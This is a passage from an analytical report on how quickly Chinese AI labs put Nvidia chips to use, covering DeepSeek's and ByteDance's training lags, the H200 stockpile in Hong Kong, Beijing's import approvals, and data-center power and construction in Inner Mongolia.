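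Other problems appeared only at this scale. Starting a job on 2,048 chips took more than 17 minutes, which slowed every test and restart, until the engineers reduced it to under 5 seconds. The same job ran at different speeds on different days until they found that about 0.5% of the machines were slow and delayed the rest. Long runs also gradually slowed down. The engineers traced this to small irregular delays in the code, for example when a program cleared unused memory, which left some chips further and further behind the others.

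Jiang and colleagues also describe a production run that trained a model with hundreds of billions of parameters on several trillion tokens. The run restarted more than 100 times over several weeks. Software found and fixed over 90% of the faults without human help, usually detecting and diagnosing them in less than ten minutes, so productive time stayed above 90%. ByteDance had operated large clusters for years, though mostly for many small jobs at once. A company without that experience would probably have needed longer to build such software.

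### 01.AI, a stockpile without a frontier model

Kai-Fu Lee, an investor and former head of Google China, founded 01.AI in 2023 to make the best large language model. By November, eight months after its creation, the company had reached a valuation of $1 billion and, according to Nunwick (2023) in *Signal*, bought enough chips for about 18 months. Its open model Yi-34B had by then reportedly outperformed Meta's Llama 2. That is fast, but Yi-34B is a small model that takes less computation to train than V3 on the same amount of data.

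In May 2024, 01.AI introduced a larger model, Yi-Large, and offered it to businesses at well below the price of OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo (Fortune, 2024). It did not become a leading model. Zhao and colleagues' list of groundbreaking models of 2024 includes Alibaba's Qwen2.5 but nothing from 01.AI, though the omission is weak evidence by itself because they work for a competitor.

By Lee's estimate, the chips should have lasted until about May 2025, so it seems unlikely that 01.AI ran out before it could train a stronger model. But the 18-month estimate depends on which models the company planned to train, and a stock large enough for models like Yi-34B might be far too small for one like V3. The company also had no hedge fund or internet business to pay for a long series of experiments.

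### The lags compared

The lag in this table is the time from purchase to release, or to publication where a company did not name its model. Exact delivery dates are not public, so most entries are ranges. The shorter figure assumes the chips arrived at the end of the purchase window, and the longer figure assumes they arrived at the start.

| Company | Chip | Purchase window | First strong model | Lag in months | Cluster size |
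|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-Flyer/DeepSeek | A100 | 2021 to mid-2022 | None known on these chips alone | – | About 10,000 |
| DeepSeek | H800 (probable) | October 2022 to October 2023 | V2, May 2024 | 7–19 | Unknown |
| DeepSeek | H800 | October 2022 to October 2023 | V3, December 2024 | 14–26 | 2,048 |
| ByteDance | A100 or A800 | By September 2023 | Unnamed model, by February 2024 | At most 16 if A800s | More than 10,000 |
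| Alibaba | H800 (probable) | October 2022 to October 2023 | Qwen2.5, 2024 | At most 26 | Unknown |
| Tencent | H800 | By November 2023 | Hunyuan; chips for each version unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| 01.AI | Nvidia, type unknown | About March to November 2023 | None; Yi-34B by November 2023 | Under 8 to Yi-34B | Unknown |

Baidu is missing from the table because no public source connects its A800 orders to a particular model. The Alibaba row is partly a guess. An and colleagues mention that Alibaba designed a network for training on H800s, but this does not prove that it trained Qwen2.5 on that network.

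Even the shortest estimate for V3 is almost twice the seven and a half months xAI took from first rack to Grok 3. The comparison slightly favors xAI, because its time is measured from when the chips arrived on site.

### What filled the months

Delivery time accounts for some of the lag when it is measured from the order. The A800s that the four internet companies had ordered by August 2023 were due by the end of the year, so the last of them could arrive more than four months after the report. The rest of the order was not due until 2024. But delivery time can't explain the lag to V3 measured from October 2023, because H800s that reached DeepSeek legally had left the seller by then, and shipping takes weeks at most.

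Housing the chips probably caused little delay at DeepSeek's scale. V3's 2,048 chips draw about 1.4 megawatts before cooling and other overhead, and many existing data centers can spare that much. High-Flyer had also spent about 1.2 billion yuan on two data centers by mid-2022. ByteDance's larger cluster of 12,288 Ampere chips needs only a few megawatts. These cases therefore can't show how long a Chinese company would take to house 100,000 chips.

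Learning to train at scale took longer. Dozens of engineers built MegaScale at a company that already ran large clusters, and the hardest faults did not show up in smaller tests. DeepSeek also had to write much of its own software, including low-level GPU instructions, to make up for the H800's slower links between chips. A lab has to do most of this work only once, so labs should absorb the next inflow of Nvidia chips faster than the one in 2023.

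Architecture and data probably filled most of the remaining time at DeepSeek. The lab needed V2 to test the design, then trial runs for 8-bit training, then a new dataset, and each step depended partly on the one before. This work greatly reduced the compute needed for training. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) reports that Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a model of similar strength without experts, took 30.84 million GPU-hours on H100s, 11 times as many as V3. DeepSeek's 2,048 chips would have needed more than 20 months to supply them. Most of the difference comes from the number of operations per token in training, which is about 2,450 billion for Llama and 250 billion for V3, according to Zhao and colleagues' figures.

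### Were chips the scarce input in 2023?

There is a good case that Chinese labs were not short of chips. High-Flyer had 10,000 A100s before it had a language-model lab, 01.AI said it had enough chips for about 18 months, and Tencent said it had enough for at least a couple more generations of its model. According to reporting cited by CSIS, the A800 and H800 were so close to the A100 and H100 that there was practically no demand for large-scale smuggling while Nvidia could sell them. DeepSeek also did not need its whole stock for V3. SemiAnalysis estimated that it had about 10,000 H800s, which could have completed pre-training in 11 days.

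Four internet companies with orders for 100,000 A800s were all larger buyers than DeepSeek, yet CSIS considered DeepSeek China's leading lab in early 2025. This suggests that chips were not the main constraint, though the four companies also needed many of their chips for other work, such as advertising and serving their users.

The evidence for scarcity mostly comes from later. In June 2024, Alibaba, Baidu and ByteDance were telling business customers with heavy usage to wait in line, according to Fortune (2024). In July, Liang said that money had never been DeepSeek's problem and that bans on chip shipments were. After R1 made DeepSeek famous, the company had outages and temporarily stopped accepting new users. It blamed cyberattacks, but CSIS thinks a shortage of computing power is a far more likely cause.

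China could also have many chips but few large clusters. Xia Lixue, who runs a Chinese AI infrastructure company, said in an interview translated by Geopolitechs that not every large company had a single domestic cluster of more than 5,000 chips. He thought a GPT-4-level model required at least 10,000. V3 later showed that 2,048 could be enough, but only with a much more efficient design than most labs had in 2023.

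The chip shortage limited the size of the models more clearly than their timing. If DeepSeek had used all of its estimated 10,000 H800s for two months, it could have performed about 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP. xAI used about 17 times that much for Grok 3, by the earlier estimate. Liang also said that Chinese companies needed two to four times as much computing for the same result, which CSIS attributes to the H800's slower links. DeepSeek's engineers seem to have eliminated much of the need for that extra computing by late 2024, though the work took up engineering time.

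In 2023, most of these labs probably needed experience and a good model design more than they needed chips. More H800s would have let DeepSeek run more experiments in parallel and perhaps release V3 a few months earlier, but it would still have needed the work on V2. By mid-2024 it had the design, so additional chips would have helped much more.

### Chips missing from the public record

Estimating any of these lags requires knowing which chips a lab used, and companies disclose little. *ByteScale* (2025), a paper by ByteDance engineers, describes experiments on more than 12,000 chips but withholds their type and exact number as confidential. DeepSeek names the chips it used for its final runs but does not disclose its whole fleet. SemiAnalysis estimated that fleet at about 50,000 Hopper chips: 10,000 H800s, 10,000 H100s and 30,000 H20s, in addition to the old A100s. Baptista reported for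 Reuters that Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, claimed DeepSeek had 50,000 H100s but gave no evidence.

Nvidia never had permission to sell H100s to China, so a lab that used them would have reason to hide it. But the design of V3 suggests that DeepSeek told the truth about which chips it used for the final run. The analyst Ben Thompson pointed out that many of V3's techniques make most sense for chips with slow connections between them, and few engineers would take the trouble to use them on H100s. The number of operations is also consistent with the reported GPU-hours. This evidence doesn't rule out that DeepSeek used other chips in earlier experiments.

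Chinese companies could also rent computing in foreign data centers, which the United States did not broadly restrict until November 2026. CSIS's industry sources describe large illegal shipments of chips to China from early 2024. If a lab relied on chips it rented or obtained after October 2023, its absorption time was shorter than the table suggests. The lab would also look more efficient than it was, because outsiders would count too few of its chips.

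### The same companies in late 2026

V3 and R1 are now almost two years old and well behind the frontier. DeepSeek has since released V4 and shifted part of its work to Huawei's chips. In 2024, ChinaTalk's *Deepseek* described a lab funded entirely by High-Flyer, with no plans to raise money. By mid-2026, DeepSeek had raised more than 50 billion yuan from outside investors and Liang himself, according to a report by Tencent's technology news site that Wu (2026) relays in *Revisiting Liang Wenfeng’s Four-Hour Transcript From a 2030 Vantage Point*. Tencent, which once had one of the country's largest stockpiles, was among the investors. Wu also reproduces an unverified transcript in which Liang recalls that DeepSeek started with "few cards", which is odd because its parent had 10,000 A100s.

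ByteDance has kept developing its training software, most recently with *MegaScale-Omni* (2026), a production system for models that combine text with other kinds of data. Khan and colleagues estimate that chips last about four years at the frontier, so the H800s of 2023 are close to the end of their useful life for the largest runs. Most of the H200s that would succeed them are still in Hong Kong.

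## The Nvidia H200 chips held in Hong Kong

In early November 2026, about 600,000 of Nvidia's H200 accelerators were in Hong Kong awaiting shipment to mainland China, six times the number of chips in xAI's first full cluster. *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), a Reuters report reprinted by AsiaOne, attributes the figure to two unnamed people. By early November, Beijing had let in only a small fraction of that number. Buyers have not started installing or using the rest, because permission and delivery have already taken almost a year.

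### From US approval to Nvidia's halt

Tang and Tran cite an estimate that President Trump's December 2025 approval and the capped license rule of January 2026 left room for sales of just under a million H200s.

By May, Washington had licensed about ten Chinese companies to buy H200s, including Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent and the online retailer JD.com, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*. Each could buy up to 100,000 chips, so ten full licenses would also total about a million.

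Very few chips arrived at first. In mid-July, the US commerce official Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). The number of licensed buyers was still growing at the time (Li, 2026, *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*).

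The first sizable deliveries came in the summer. The Financial Times reported in August that ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 H200s in the preceding weeks. By November, one of Reuters' sources said several major internet companies had each obtained about that many. If "several" means three to six companies, about 30,000 to 60,000 chips had entered the mainland this way.

On November 17, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told analysts that the company had stopped shipping licensed Hopper chips, which include the H200, to China. She did not explain the decision or say whether it was permanent, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Jensen Huang, who had lobbied for the sales for months, had resigned the week before, and the US government had just issued its rule on foreign data centers that serve Chinese companies.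 On the day of the call, Nvidia also announced a board committee on national security and export controls, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). Any of these could have contributed to the decision, and Nvidia may also have seen little point in shipping more chips while Beijing kept most of them out.

### Sales compared with the stockpile

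Kress also disclosed that Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter that ended on October 25. Nvidia's August forecast of $108 billion in total revenue for the quarter had assumed no revenue from data-center chips in China.

The sales figure gives a rough count of the chips. An eight-chip H200 server cost more than 6 million yuan on China's unofficial market at the end of October. A year earlier it cost about a third as much, or roughly $35,000 per chip, including the chip's share of the server. At that price, $2.4 billion buys just under 70,000 chips. Nvidia doesn't supply every part of a server, so it probably received less per chip and sold somewhat more chips, perhaps up to 100,000.

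This fits the deliveries to the mainland plus some of the chips in Hong Kong. It doesn't fit the sale of all 600,000 chips, which would have brought in roughly $15 billion to $20 billion, so Nvidia or its partners probably still own most of them. The Financial Times reported in August that Nvidia held about 500,000 H200s built largely for Chinese customers, and these may be mostly the same chips.

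Kessler's July statement is harder to reconcile with the stockpile because it included Hong Kong. Most of the chips may have moved to Hong Kong in the following 16 weeks, he may have counted only chips that had reached a licensed buyer, or the estimate of 600,000 may be too high.

If Tencent has paid for chips in a Hong Kong warehouse, it will keep pressing for permission to use them. If Nvidia still owns the chips, it could sell them to customers in other countries, and fewer would then reach China.

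### Beijing's import approvals

Every purchase of H200s for the mainland needs approval from the National Development and Reform Commission, China's main economic planning agency, which decides case by case. Tom's Hardware describes the result as a blockade that lasted until the summer. Technopolis News reports that Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, said Beijing would rather create demand for its own chip industry than keep relying on better Nvidia hardware.

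In July the technology publication The Information reported that Chinese officials had told companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek they could get permission to buy limited numbers of H200s for training. The approvals might total fewer than 200,000 chips. Officials wanted the companies to give priority to Chinese processors for inference (running finished models for users).

This division reflects what the domestic chips can do. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Nvidia was "stuck" with half a million chips*, an account of the Financial Times report, Chinese labs increasingly use local chips for inference, but most still rely on Nvidia for training. Regulators relaxed the restrictions because they worried about holding back Chinese developers trying to match the newest American models. The policy therefore lets in enough chips to keep the leading labs competitive but leaves most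 of the market to Huawei and other Chinese manufacturers.

Once the agency approved a purchase, the chips moved quickly. The August report of deliveries came about a month after the July report of a partial opening. Lenovo, which builds servers around Nvidia's chips, told its Chinese customers in August that they could resume ordering H200 products, though each order still needed the agency's approval.

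Chinese companies also looked for ways around the restriction. Three people told Reuters that small quantities of H200s had entered China through intermediaries and indirect routes. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, a weaker product that US rules allow, at a combined list price of over $35 billion. That is nearly 15 times Nvidia's licensed Hopper sales to China in the August to October quarter.

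### Hong Kong's data centers and power

Beijing let the companies use the rest of their allowance. But it wanted most of the chips to stay outside the mainland, as *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) also reports. Regulators pointed buyers to Hong Kong, which lies outside China's customs border, so chips can enter it without counting as imports to the mainland. US export controls treat Hong Kong as part of China, according to Morrison Foerster, but the American licenses cover use there. A company in Beijing or Shenzhen could therefore run a cluster in Hong Kong remotely, with both governments' consent.

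Hong Kong has too few suitable data centers, and a power shortage makes it hard to build more soon. Nvidia rates its eight-chip H200 server at a maximum of 10.2 kilowatts, or about 1.3 kilowatts per chip. Epoch AI estimates Colossus's IT power at 139 megawatts for 100,000 H100s, or about 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including network equipment. The H200 has the same design power as the H100, so both figures apply. At those rates, 600,000 chips would need 780 to 840 megawatts.

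| Quantity of H200s | Chips | IT power at 1.3 kW per chip |
|---|---|---|
| One company's summer delivery | About 10,000 | 13 MW |
| Most that one company may buy under its US license | 100,000 | 130 MW |
| Reported limit on Beijing's approvals | Under 200,000 | Under 260 MW |
| Stockpile in Hong Kong | About 600,000 | 780 MW |
| Estimated limit under the US rule | Just under 1,000,000 | About 1,300 MW |

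Cooling and other overhead would raise the stockpile's total power demand to around a gigawatt. Hong Kong uses about 5 gigawatts of electricity on average. Its data centers together probably have a capacity of several hundred megawatts, most of it designed for ordinary servers that need far less power and cooling per rack. Running the whole stockpile in the city would therefore require at least doubling its data-center capacity and would add perhaps a fifth to its electricity demand. The Colossus 2 data center is about the right size for these chips.

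Part of the stockpile would be easier to place. One company's full allowance of 100,000 chips needs about as much power as xAI's first Colossus. But xAI had lenient regulators and room for gas generators, and a company would struggle to find either in Hong Kong. Batches of 10,000 chips, with each batch needing 13 megawatts, might fit into existing buildings.

Southeast Asia used to be an alternative to Hong Kong, and Chinese companies have rented Nvidia chips there. But the US rule of November 2026 restricts such rentals and adds license requirements for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, with an exception for many American companies. A Chinese buyer that can't find power in Hong Kong therefore can't simply send the chips to Malaysia.

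### What the summer deliveries could have trained

ByteDance and Tencent could each have put their 10,000 chips to work quickly, because a batch of that size needs little power and both companies already had training code for Nvidia chips. Getting the chips running might have taken three weeks, slightly longer than xAI needed to start its first training. If the chips were on site by August 19, when news of the deliveries appeared, training could have begun around September 9.

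At the 40% MFU and 90% productive time assumed earlier, 10,000 H200s perform about 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP per day. By December 5 they could have performed about 2.7 × 10^25, eight times the computation used in DeepSeek-V3's pre-training. To release a model by then, a company would have had to stop pre-training around early November to leave time for post-training and evaluation. That allows 57 days of pre-training and about 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP, more than five times V3's total. Training with 8-bit numbers could raise these figures, although DeepSeek's chips did no more work per second with them than this example assumes.

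A run on the scale of the largest American models was out of reach. Matching the roughly 3 × 10^26 FLOP estimated earlier for Grok 3 would take 10,000 H200s more than two and a half years. ByteDance or Tencent could do more by combining the H200s with older chips, but the delivery would then be only part of a larger cluster.

The companies could also have used the chips to improve an existing model. DeepSeek's R1 took 147,000 GPU-hours of reinforcement learning and related work, or less than 15 hours on 10,000 chips. A real project would use fewer chips for longer, because this kind of work doesn't run efficiently on so many at once. Or the companies could have used the H200s for experiments, which rarely become public.

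There is no public evidence of what ByteDance or Tencent did with the H200s. Neither company answered Reuters' questions in November, and no known model has a confirmed link to the deliveries. A strong new model from either company would not prove that it used the H200s, since the model could have been trained on other chips. According to Technopolis News, every leading Chinese model shows signs of training on Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips, which are newer than the H200 and barred from China by US rules. The export lawyer Dan Fisher-Owens thinks this training may have taken place in data centers abroad.

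### A physical limit or a political choice

The stockpile is weak evidence that physical limits slow down a sudden inflow of chips. The Financial Times report can make it look as if Hong Kong had too many chips for its available power, but that shortage matters only because Beijing steered the chips there. The mainland has far more power and many more data centers, and the National Development and Reform Commission could approve the imports in a day. Feldgoise's explanation, that Beijing is protecting demand for Chinese chips, would account for the delay even if there were enough data centers.

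Prices also suggest that buyers on the mainland have somewhere to put more H200s. Few companies would pay triple the old price for a server and leave it switched off. James suggests that Chinese chips had already captured the market by the time the H200s arrived, but this is hard to reconcile with the price, at least for training. The order for 3 million graphics cards also suggests that buyers have somewhere to put more chips. If each card drew only 300 watts, the order would need 900 megawatts, more than the H200s in Hong Kong would need. However, the buyers could spread these cards over many small sites, while a large training run needs its chips close together.

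Reuters also examined more than 150 procurement notices, contracts and company disclosures from mainland China (*Jensen Huang exit and US scrutiny imperil $3 billion*, 2026). It found projects worth over 23 billion yuan ($3.2 billion) designed around restricted Nvidia processors, from the wealthy coast to remote western provinces. That sum includes both planned and finished installations, and it covers buildings and power systems. It is still small compared with the value of the stockpile, since at the earlier price of about $35,000 per chip, servers for 600,000 H200s would cost $21 billion before any spending on buildings.

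The summer deliveries were too small to show whether the mainland could absorb all 600,000 chips quickly, because a company that finds 13 megawatts within weeks may need much longer to find 130. Even with enough finished halls, a single crew working at xAI's fastest estimated pace, 3,400 chips a day, would need almost six months to install the stockpile. Ten companies each working at that pace could finish in under three weeks.

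The delay so far is mainly the result of a political choice, so it is weak evidence of how fast Chinese companies could put the chips to use. A change of policy in Beijing would end the wait for import permission, but the companies would still have to do the building, testing and training. They have had most of a year to prepare sites, which may have helped with the building. But a company that doesn't know whether its chips will ever arrive has little reason to keep a powered hall empty for them, and may have filled it with Huawei's chips instead.

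Since November 17, Beijing's consent may no longer be enough to bring the H200s in. Nvidia would also have to resume shipments and, if it still owns any of the chips in Hong Kong, be willing to sell them to Chinese buyers. Beijing also now has more to lose by refusing the chips. When Chinese labs could rent newer Nvidia chips abroad, keeping the H200s out did them limited harm. The investment bank Jefferies expects the new US rule to reduce Nvidia's data-center revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion next year, which suggests that Chinese companies were using a lot of computing abroad. If they lose much of it, Beijing will have a stronger reason to let the H200s in, though the chips will be older by then.

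## Power, cooling and buildings in Inner Mongolia

If Beijing let the 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong enter the mainland, they would need around a gigawatt of power, including cooling and other overhead. *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage* (Yew and Wen, 2026) reports that China generated 10.6 trillion kilowatt-hours of electricity in 2025, 2.4 times as much as the United States. That is an average of about 1,200 gigawatts, so the chips would use less than 0.1% of it.

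It is harder to estimate how many finished halls could take the chips. China is building many of its new halls in Inner Mongolia, a northern region with strong wind, cool weather and cheap land. Satellite images of a Huawei campus there are one of the best public records of how much computing such a site holds and how long it took to build.

### Huawei's Horinger campus

Huawei began clearing land at Horinger, near the regional capital Hohhot, in October 2023. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) of Epoch AI estimate the campus's power from the cooling equipment on and around its buildings. Almost all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, so the cooling has to remove heat about as fast as the computers draw power. Cottier and Bye count the visible cooling units, estimate from their type and size how much heat they can remove,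 and convert the result into IT power.

The images also show which buildings probably hold AI chips. The campus has three zones of nearly identical three-story buildings, but those in the North zone have few cooling towers. AI servers tend to use more than ten times as much power as average servers in the same space, so Cottier and Bye leave that zone out. Four apparently complete buildings in the other two zones have enough cooling for up to 286 megawatts of IT power.

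Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that the power now in use is lower, at about 170 megawatts. Servers reportedly fill about 76% of the racks in the surrounding development zone, and 76% of 286 megawatts is about 217. Subtracting about 46 megawatts for one of the four buildings, which was not yet running, leaves about 170. The occupancy adjustment is the less certain of the two, because the 76% figure describes the whole zone and Huawei's own buildings could be fuller or emptier.

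Cottier and Bye judged whether a building was running by looking for water vapor above the cooling towers and colored "ghosts" around the fans, which indicate moving blades. These signs can't show how hard the computers inside are working or which chips they use. Cottier and Bye assume that Huawei filled each building with the mix of chips it had sold four months earlier. That gives about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older 910Bs, with the combined computing power of 81,000 H100s (90% confidence interval: 36,000 to 141,000). Colossus 2 has about 14 times as much.

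The estimate works out to 1.5 kilowatts per chip. heise's *Huawei competes against Nvidia with many chips* gives a power draw of about 560 kilowatts for Huawei's CloudMatrix 384, a supernode of 384 Ascend 910Cs, which is also about 1.5 kilowatts per chip.

Epoch AI expects Horinger to have 351 megawatts and the equivalent of 141,000 H100s by early 2028. That would double today's power but raise computing capacity by only about three quarters. The last building will use Huawei's Ascend 950 chips, each of which does about half as much arithmetic as an H100, by Epoch AI's numbers.

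### What a hall needs before it can take dense servers

In images from February 2025, Building 4 at Horinger was structurally complete except for several cooling towers. By June, workers had mostly finished the paving and landscaping around it. But Epoch AI did not see it operating until May 2026, 15 months after the February images. It is unclear whether Huawei was waiting for equipment or for chips.

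A hall first needs a substation to take electricity from a high-voltage line and lower the voltage, often to about 10 kilovolts. Smaller transformers near the hall lower it again. In an outage, batteries keep the servers running until diesel generators start. A training job can resume from a checkpoint, so an operator in a hurry could accept less backup power, but this is harder if the hall also serves users.

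Cooling takes 60 to 80% of the electricity that does not go to the computers, according to a SemiAnalysis rule of thumb. In an air-cooled hall, fans push cold air through the servers, and the warmed air passes its heat to water that carries it outside. In a liquid-cooled hall, coolant flows through metal plates attached to the chips. H200 servers come in air-cooled and liquid-cooled versions. Nvidia's newer GB200 racks need liquid cooling and draw up to 130 kilowatts each, according to SemiAnalysis.

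Most older halls can't remove that much heat from one rack. An eight-chip H200 server draws up to 10.2 kilowatts, so a hall with 10 kilowatts of cooling per rack could hold about one server in each and would need 12,500 racks for 100,000 chips. With four servers per rack, at about 41 kilowatts, the same chips fit in 3,125 racks, and the cables between them are much shorter. Huawei offers hall designs for 50, 70 and 132 kilowatts per rack.

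Dense racks are also heavy. Blackridge Research's *Huawei Releases AI Data Center Reference Design White Paper* reports that Huawei's guide to AI data centers lists floor height and load-bearing capacity among the problems they cause. A company can add cooling units outside an old building, but strengthening an upper floor is harder. The hall also needs optical fiber between the racks for the training network, and to outside networks for moving data and finished models.

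Using a wind farm's spare electricity therefore also requires a power line to the site, a substation, and a building with enough cooling. China's new five-year plan addresses the first of these needs. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), the plan describes computing as a new source of power demand and calls for connecting it directly to clean energy.

### Galaxy and DeepSeek's planned data center

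Galaxy, a campus in Ulanqab about 350 kilometers from Beijing, is an example of such a direct connection. Its owner, the wind turbine maker Envision, built wind farms and a dedicated power line to supply the site. It also made the batteries that smooth the load and helped design a prefabricated substation. Liquid-cooled and air-cooled servers share one water loop with no central chiller plant, which could make it easier to house either version of the H200.

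Envision opened the campus's 120-megawatt first phase on August 6, 2026. SemiAnalysis staff toured the campus in September, and *We Visited China's Stargate in Inner Mongolia* (Tan, Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues, 2026) reports that Envision delivered this phase within a year at a fifth of US costs. Data Center Map's *Envision Galaxy Campus* gives a scheduled construction start of April 2025, 16 months before the opening. Work may have started later than scheduled, or the one-year figure may exclude site preparation. At 1.3 kilowatts per chip, the first phase could run about 92,000 H200s.

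Tan and colleagues put the planned total at up to 800 megawatts of IT power, in four phases that Envision expects to finish by the end of 2027. Envision's own figure is 2 gigawatts, according to Global Times' *Envision, DeepSeek’s Ulanqab pivot taps China’s energy strengths, natl plan* (2026). Cooling could not account for the 1.2-gigawatt difference, so Envision may be counting later phases that Tan and colleagues leave out.

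Envision's claim that Galaxy can run a million chips should be read with the same care. China Daily's *Ulaanqab seen as hub for mega AI data centers* (2026) applies it to the building that had just opened, while Enerdata's *Envision commissions 2 GW AI data centre in Inner Mongolia (China)* (2026) applies it to the finished campus. A million H200s would need 1,300 megawatts, more than ten times the power capacity of the first phase.

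DeepSeek's plans for the region are less certain. Global Times relays a Bloomberg report that the lab wanted a gigawatt of computing in Ulanqab. It also mentions that DeepSeek had advertised a job there for a data-center engineer. But in August, China Daily's sources said DeepSeek and the local authorities had not committed to a site, and the lab was renting a limited amount of equipment from local providers.

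By September the reports were more specific. According to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026), the lab plans to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950DT chips in a data center it is building in the region. It intends to use them for inference and has no current plans to train on them. Epoch AI's projection for the last Horinger building implies about 1.8 kilowatts per chip, so 160,000 would draw about 280 megawatts and provide about as much compute as 78,000 H100s. The same 280 megawatts could run more than 210,000 H200s.

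The schedule depends on how many chips Huawei can make. A sudden delivery of Nvidia chips could remove the main cause of delay for a project like this, if the building is ready before they arrive.

### Building times in China and the United States

*The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) says that China routinely completes 100-megawatt data centers in under 12 months, and attributes this to ample power and labor and an absence of public protest. Tan and colleagues cite a local report of nearly 30,000 construction workers on 22 data-center projects in the zone around Galaxy.

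In the United States, developers often wait longest for the grid. Yew and Wen cite an International Energy Agency estimate that new transmission lines in advanced economies can take four to eight years. Waiting times for critical grid components have doubled in three years. Martucci (2026), in *The data center boom continues apace, but projects face mounting obstacles*, also lists local opposition and shortages of skilled labor as obstacles. SemiAnalysis expects the United States to run short of electricians in 2027.

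These delays do not affect every American project equally. The world's largest AI data centers go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. A developer can choose a site with an existing grid connection or, like xAI, start with power from gas turbines. SemiAnalysis rejects a widely reported estimate that only 5 of the 12 gigawatts due in the United States in 2026 were under construction. By its count, the two largest cloud companies alone were building more than 5 gigawatts.

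Horinger was not especially fast by comparison. Its first AI building was running 20 months after land clearing began, and later ones took longer.

| Horinger building | IT power | Structure complete | Running |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42 MW | By February 2025 | By June 2025 |
| 4 | 45 MW | February 2025, except cooling towers | By May 2026 |
| 5 | 83 MW | Between May and August 2026 | By August 2026 |
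| 2 | 46 MW | By June 2026 | December 2026 (expected) |
| 6 | 135 MW | Under construction | February 2028 (expected) |

Epoch AI estimates that earlier buildings took about two years from the start of the shell to nearly full operation, and that a similar one at Huawei's Wuhu campus took 550 days. Both periods are much longer than a landlord's 12 months, but the landlord's work ends when the hall is ready for servers, and the tenant then has to fill it. At GDS, one of China's largest data-center landlords, filling a hall takes another 12 months, according to *GDS Q3 2026* (Sean, 2026).

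A large inflow would probably shorten the second of those years. Chinese tenants have had to wait for scarce chips, but a company with a warehouse full of H200s could fill a hall as fast as its technicians could install them. Epoch AI allows three months to fill Building 2 with servers after the structure is complete.

### Replacing Ascend chips with H200s

A company that can't wait for a new hall could replace the old chips in an existing one. At 1.3 kilowatts per chip, Horinger's 170 megawatts would run about 130,000 H200s. By SemiAnalysis's figures, the expanded Colossus 1 has the same power per chip, with about 300 megawatts for some 230,000 Nvidia chips.

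An H200 does about as much arithmetic as an H100, so refitting the campus with 130,000 H200s would give it about 60% more computing than the 81,000 H100-equivalents Epoch AI estimates it has now. The gain is uncertain, because at the top of Epoch AI's range the existing Ascend chips would already provide more computing than 130,000 H200s. But that range may partly reflect uncertainty about the site's power, and if the site has more power than estimated, it would also have room for more H200s.

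The heat per rack would be manageable. A CloudMatrix 384 fills 16 racks that draw an average of 35 kilowatts each, and a rack with three H200 servers would draw about 31. But workers would have to remove about 113,000 Ascend chips, adapt the power and coolant connections, and replace Huawei's network with switches and cables for the Nvidia servers. At xAI's fastest estimated pace, installing 130,000 chips would take 38 days, not counting removal and testing. The site's users would also need versions of their programs that run on Nvidia's software.

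Huawei has little reason to do any of this, since it owns the chips at Horinger and competes with Nvidia. China would also gain less than 130,000 H200s' worth of computing. If the displaced Ascend chips could not be used elsewhere, the net gain would be about 49,000 H100-equivalents.

Alibaba has a better candidate for a refit. Epoch AI's *Alibaba Zhangbei* (2026) describes a data center in Hebei province, near Beijing, with 169 megawatts of IT power. Its chips, probably Nvidia H20s, have the combined computing power of only 32,000 H100s. H200s could provide about four times as much computing power on the same electricity, and programs written for the H20 would need little change. Alibaba has a US license to buy H200s, but it would first have to find other chips for the work the H20s do now.

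### China's idle data centers

Refits would be unnecessary if China had enough empty halls, and reports of idle data centers go back several years. The Star's *Tech war* (2024) cites an HSBC analyst who said some government-backed centers sat unused because they were too small or too far from the biggest cities. AIwire (2025) cites Chinese news reports that up to 80% of newly built computing resources were unused.

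The oversupply has not gone away. By June 2026 China had more than 500 AI computing centers in operation and nearly 400 more planned or under construction, according to *全国500座智算中心* (赛格大道, 2026), a Chinese commentary. They run at about 30% of capacity on average, according to an estimate it cites from a research institute of the server maker Inspur. The commentary attributes the oversupply to how China judges local officials, who get credit for money invested and racks built, whether or not anyone uses them.

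The commentary also cites official research finding that customers used only 1.4 billion of the 3.8 billion chip-hours available in 2025. But 3.8 billion chip-hours equals only about 430,000 chips running all year. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei had sold 1.5 million Ascend 910Bs and 910Cs by March 2026, so the statistic probably leaves out much of the country's computing. The chief executive of Alibaba's cloud business says almost none of its chips are idle.

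Low utilization doesn't necessarily mean free space either. Guancha's *中国算力过剩是个伪命题，但比它更危险的事正在发生* (2026), a Chinese analysis of the oversupply, distinguishes five measures called utilization, including the share of racks filled with equipment, the load on the chips and the share of computing that earns money. For housing H200s, the share of filled racks matters most, because if a center is full of idle chips, someone has to remove them before new ones can be installed.

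Guancha describes a western data center built for 1,000 chips with fewer than half its racks filled. It could take several hundred H200s at most. A developer would need hundreds of such centers to house 100,000 chips, and the links between cities are too slow for a large pre-training run to use them as one cluster. Tom's Hardware reports that Beijing wants to pool surplus computing in a national network, but the mix of Nvidia and Huawei systems makes that harder.

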